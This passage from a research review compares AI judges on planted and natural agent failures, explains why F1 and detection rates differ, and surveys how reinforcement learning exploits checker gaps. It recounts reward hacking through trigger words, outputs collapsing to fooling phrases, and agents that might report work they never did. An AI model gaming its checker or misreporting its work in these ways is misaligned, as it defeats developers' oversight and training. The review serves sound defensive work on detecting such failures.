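Sanayei and colleagues ran their judges on planted failures, as described earlier, and also on 100 ordinary episodes from the same kind of agent. Two annotators graded 2,586 criteria for these episodes, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The agent had failed about 30% of the criteria. The published error counts imply these rates, in the judges' default settings:

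| Judge | Natural failures detected | False alarms | Net detection, natural | Net detection, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | 95 points | 95 points |
| Gandalf | 94% | 4% | 90 points | 9 points |
| Archipelago | 92% | 4% | 89 points | 8 points |
| Autorubric | 83% | 31% | 52 points | −17 points |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 86% | 60% | 25 points | 36 points |

SAURON performed almost the same on planted and natural failures, while Gandalf and Archipelago performed much better on the natural ones. A developer with only the planted results would have dismissed Gandalf and Archipelago, even though both judges were nearly as good as SAURON on this agent's actual mistakes.

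Much of the gap arises because the mix of failure types differs between the planted and natural sets. Many of the planted failures are visible only in the trace, which Gandalf and Archipelago had no access to, while only 16% of the natural criteria concern the agent's process rather than its results.

The mix can't be the whole explanation, because Gandalf did well on the natural process criteria too, with an F1 of 0.90 against SAURON's 0.97. An agent that skips a step often leaves other evidence, such as a missing file or a reply that never mentions the step. The planted version deletes one call from the trace and leaves everything else as though the call had happened. Honest mistakes rarely look like this, but a judge would see roughly the same thing if an agent learned to report work it hadn't done. So the planted test may still be the better guide to how well these judges would work in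 training, even though its errors are unlike the present agent's.

It can be unclear what counts as a natural failure, a problem that planted failures avoid by design. In one case, a criterion required the billing date "May 22, 2026" and the report gave only "May 22". The annotators accepted this, but SAURON did not. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of SAURON's disagreements with the annotators and found that all but three were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed.

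### Why 97% and 0.53 are not comparable

SAURON's results look much worse on TRAIL, a collection of 148 recorded runs in which annotators marked 841 natural errors in 21 categories. With the same underlying model, its F1 was 0.53 on the 117 runs from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 0.68 on the 31 from SWE-bench. F1 and the 97% detection rate measure different things, so these scores don't show that detection drops to not much more than half.

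In the planted test, each criterion names the action or value to check. On TRAIL, the judge has to decide for each of 21 error categories whether a long run contains one. It also has only the trace, because TRAIL doesn't include the state the agents left behind.

F1 depends on how common the errors are as well. If a share *π* of runs contains an error of a given category, and the judge has detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, then

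$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi D}{\pi(1+D) + (1-\pi)F}$$

With SAURON's rates on planted errors (97% detected, 2% false alarms), F1 is 0.97 when half the runs contain the error, 0.83 when 5% do, and 0.49 when 1% do. But rarity alone can't explain a score of 0.53. To score that low, a category would have to appear in only one or two of the 117 runs, and TRAIL's average gives such rare categories very little weight.

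Disagreement over categories probably explains more of the shortfall. A judge that finds an error but assigns it to a neighbouring category can be penalised twice, for a miss in one category and a false alarm in the other. On the GAIA runs, SAURON recovered 73% of the marked locations but only 44% of the marked pairs of location and category, so it often found the right place but chose a different category. It is impossible to tell from these results how much of the remaining shortfall comes from harder errors and how much from the missing state.

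Injected errors can be easier or harder to detect than real ones. For instance, Skywork-PRM-7B scored much closer to GPT-4o on PRMBench's injected errors than on ProcessBench's real ones, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. No standard adjustment converts a score on injected errors into a score on real ones.

Some planted errors may rarely occur naturally. Abrich got two duplicates past AppWorld's tests, a repeated payment request and a song added to a queue twice. The repeated payment request also appears in the benchmark's 8,190 published baseline runs, six of which left two identical requests in the database, but no run added a song to a queue twice. These runs don't cover the tasks with the faulty tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur on those tasks, but they suggest fixing the payment test first. Abrich also warns against treating the planted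 errors as a sample of natural ones.

### Why training finds the gaps

In a fixed test, the tester chooses the proportion of each error family. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs determine the proportions, and the checker's mistakes can shift them towards the errors it accepts. As shown earlier, a new mix of errors changes the detection rate even if the checker stays the same.

Random mistakes by the checker don't have this effect, because no wording makes a wrong answer more likely to pass, and the model can earn more reward only by being right more often. They do slow learning, because they narrow the reward gap between right and wrong answers.

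Suppose the checker accepts every answer that starts with "Certainly", right or wrong. A model that gets half its sums right earns 0.5 on average without the word and 1 with it, and adding the word is much easier than improving at arithmetic. Once every answer starts with it, all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and training can no longer improve the model's arithmetic.

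Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building mistakes into an otherwise exact checker. They trained small models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

| Mistake built into the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
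| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses |

With an exact checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. It stalled at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python". Accuracy was much lower with "python" because the model began writing code that it couldn't run and made up the output, while with "Certainly" it added the word and did the sum much as before. In one example with "python", it gave −33.054 for the sum above, where the correct answer is 79.637.

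The checker's error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Among checkers that accepted near misses, one that was lopsided around the right answer led to collapse, while a symmetrical one with a strictly higher error rate led only to a stall.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and reached the same general conclusion, that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Checkers without deliberately added errors gave similar results. When a model was trained against one of the judges that Zhao and colleagues had fooled with near-empty answers, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu used a judge that answers yes or no, and five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs.

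Random errors can do more than slow learning. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. A developer with a limited budget may be unable to train long enough to make up for the noise.

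Models also don't learn to exploit every gap during training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models didn't exploit a trigger that fooled the checker only half the time. Wang, Hao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In the study of leaky reward suites, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the share of undeserved rewards didn't grow over 800 steps.

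Training seems to reinforce a triggering feature only if the model produces it often enough and it reliably raises the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' experiments followed the product of these two factors. A tester can estimate both before training, by counting how often the upstream model's outputs already contain a feature and by adding that feature to corrupted outputs to see how many more the checker accepts. The estimate should cover a large sample of outputs because even a rare feature can spread. Ray's template searches settled on accepted wrong outputs after a handful of queries, but they are weaker evidence of what training will reinforce because the exploits were already in the pool.

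Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents. The prediction that agents will exploit gaps like AppWorld's duplicate payment is therefore still an extrapolation, apart from isolated cases such as the code-like answers that fooled Gaia2's verifier.

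### Are injected errors too artificial?

The objection is a good one when someone uses a score on injected errors to estimate performance in actual use. Such an estimate can be far off, as with Gandalf's 9 points against 90.

Real errors have problems too, because they take a lot of work to label and annotators sometimes disagree. On the personal-assistant runs, annotators agreed on 95% of criteria before anyone settled their disagreements, which is high but still makes a detection rate of 97% hard to interpret. Some kinds of error are also too rare to collect. If one output in 1,000 contains an unauthorized message, finding 49 examples means reading about 49,000 outputs. A tester can instead make 49 by editing recorded runs, and knows exactly what is wrong with each.

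Injecting errors is easiest to justify before training, because the errors that matter most may not exist yet. A model that has never had an incentive to fake tool results won't produce examples of them, and by the time real examples appear, training will already have reinforced the behavior.

Injected errors include only the kinds that somebody thought of. They are useful for testing whether a checker can detect a particular error, but estimating how often it will miss errors in use is better done with real ones. A developer usually needs to know both, which is a reason to run both tests and look at where the results differ.

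### A routine for validating the test

**Real errors need to be collected from accepted outputs as well as rejected ones.** Reviewers who read only what the checker rejected never see the errors it missed. If there are too many accepted outputs to read, reviewers can sample them. Suppose a checker rejects 300 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 240 of the 300 are really wrong. They also read 485 of the 9,700 accepted outputs, or one in 20, and find six wrong. That suggests that about 120 of the accepted outputs are wrong, and that the checker detected 240 of 360 errors, or 67%. Because the estimate of missed errors rests on only six found in the sample, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Reading more accepted outputs would narrow this range.

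**Compare detection family by family.** Reviewers should sort the real errors into families without seeing the checker's verdicts, and keep a category for errors that fit none. Suppose they read a random sample of outputs until they have found 100 errors (the numbers are made up):

| Family | Injected errors caught | Real errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 190 of 200 (95%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
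| Citations | 160 of 200 (80%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Part of the question unanswered | Not tested | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The results on injected and real arithmetic errors differ by 5 points, which is within the margin of about 8, so they show no sign of a problem. The citation results differ by 35 points, which exceeds the margin of about 23. The injected citation errors are evidently easier to catch than the real ones, so the tester should read the 11 real errors that the checker missed and write injected errors like them. Unanswered questions need their own family of injected errors.

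Weighting injected error families by their shares of the real errors corrects for the mix of families, but not for a family that is unrealistic or missing, so those problems should be fixed first. The plain average for the two injected families is 87.5%. Weighting raises it to 91%, further from the true figure of 69%.

A checker that a developer has repaired using the tester's corrupted outputs will naturally do well on more of the same, so the tester needs to keep some families of errors out of the repair to find the weaknesses that remain. Li, Wu and Liu trained judges to reject the phrases that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets, and the average number of wrongly accepted outputs during training fell from 655 to 42. When they searched again, they found new phrases that the repaired judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases. Once a held-out family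 has guided a repair, the tester needs another.

**The retest after each repair should cover everything, including the clean controls.** Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which 62% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. Such a test blocks the correct answer as well as the exploit, but it would look completely successful if only the corrupted outputs were rerun.

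Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the checker has an exploitable gap, measuring at the end may be too late. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. A developer can instead have people, or a slower and more reliable checker, grade a small sample every few dozen steps, and stop training if the reward rises but these grades do not.

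Stopping training is more effective than occasionally correcting it with an exact checker. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an exact one at intervals. When they did this every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. It is better to find the phrase or format that has become common and add it to both right and wrong answers as a new error family, so that the repair can be tested before training resumes.
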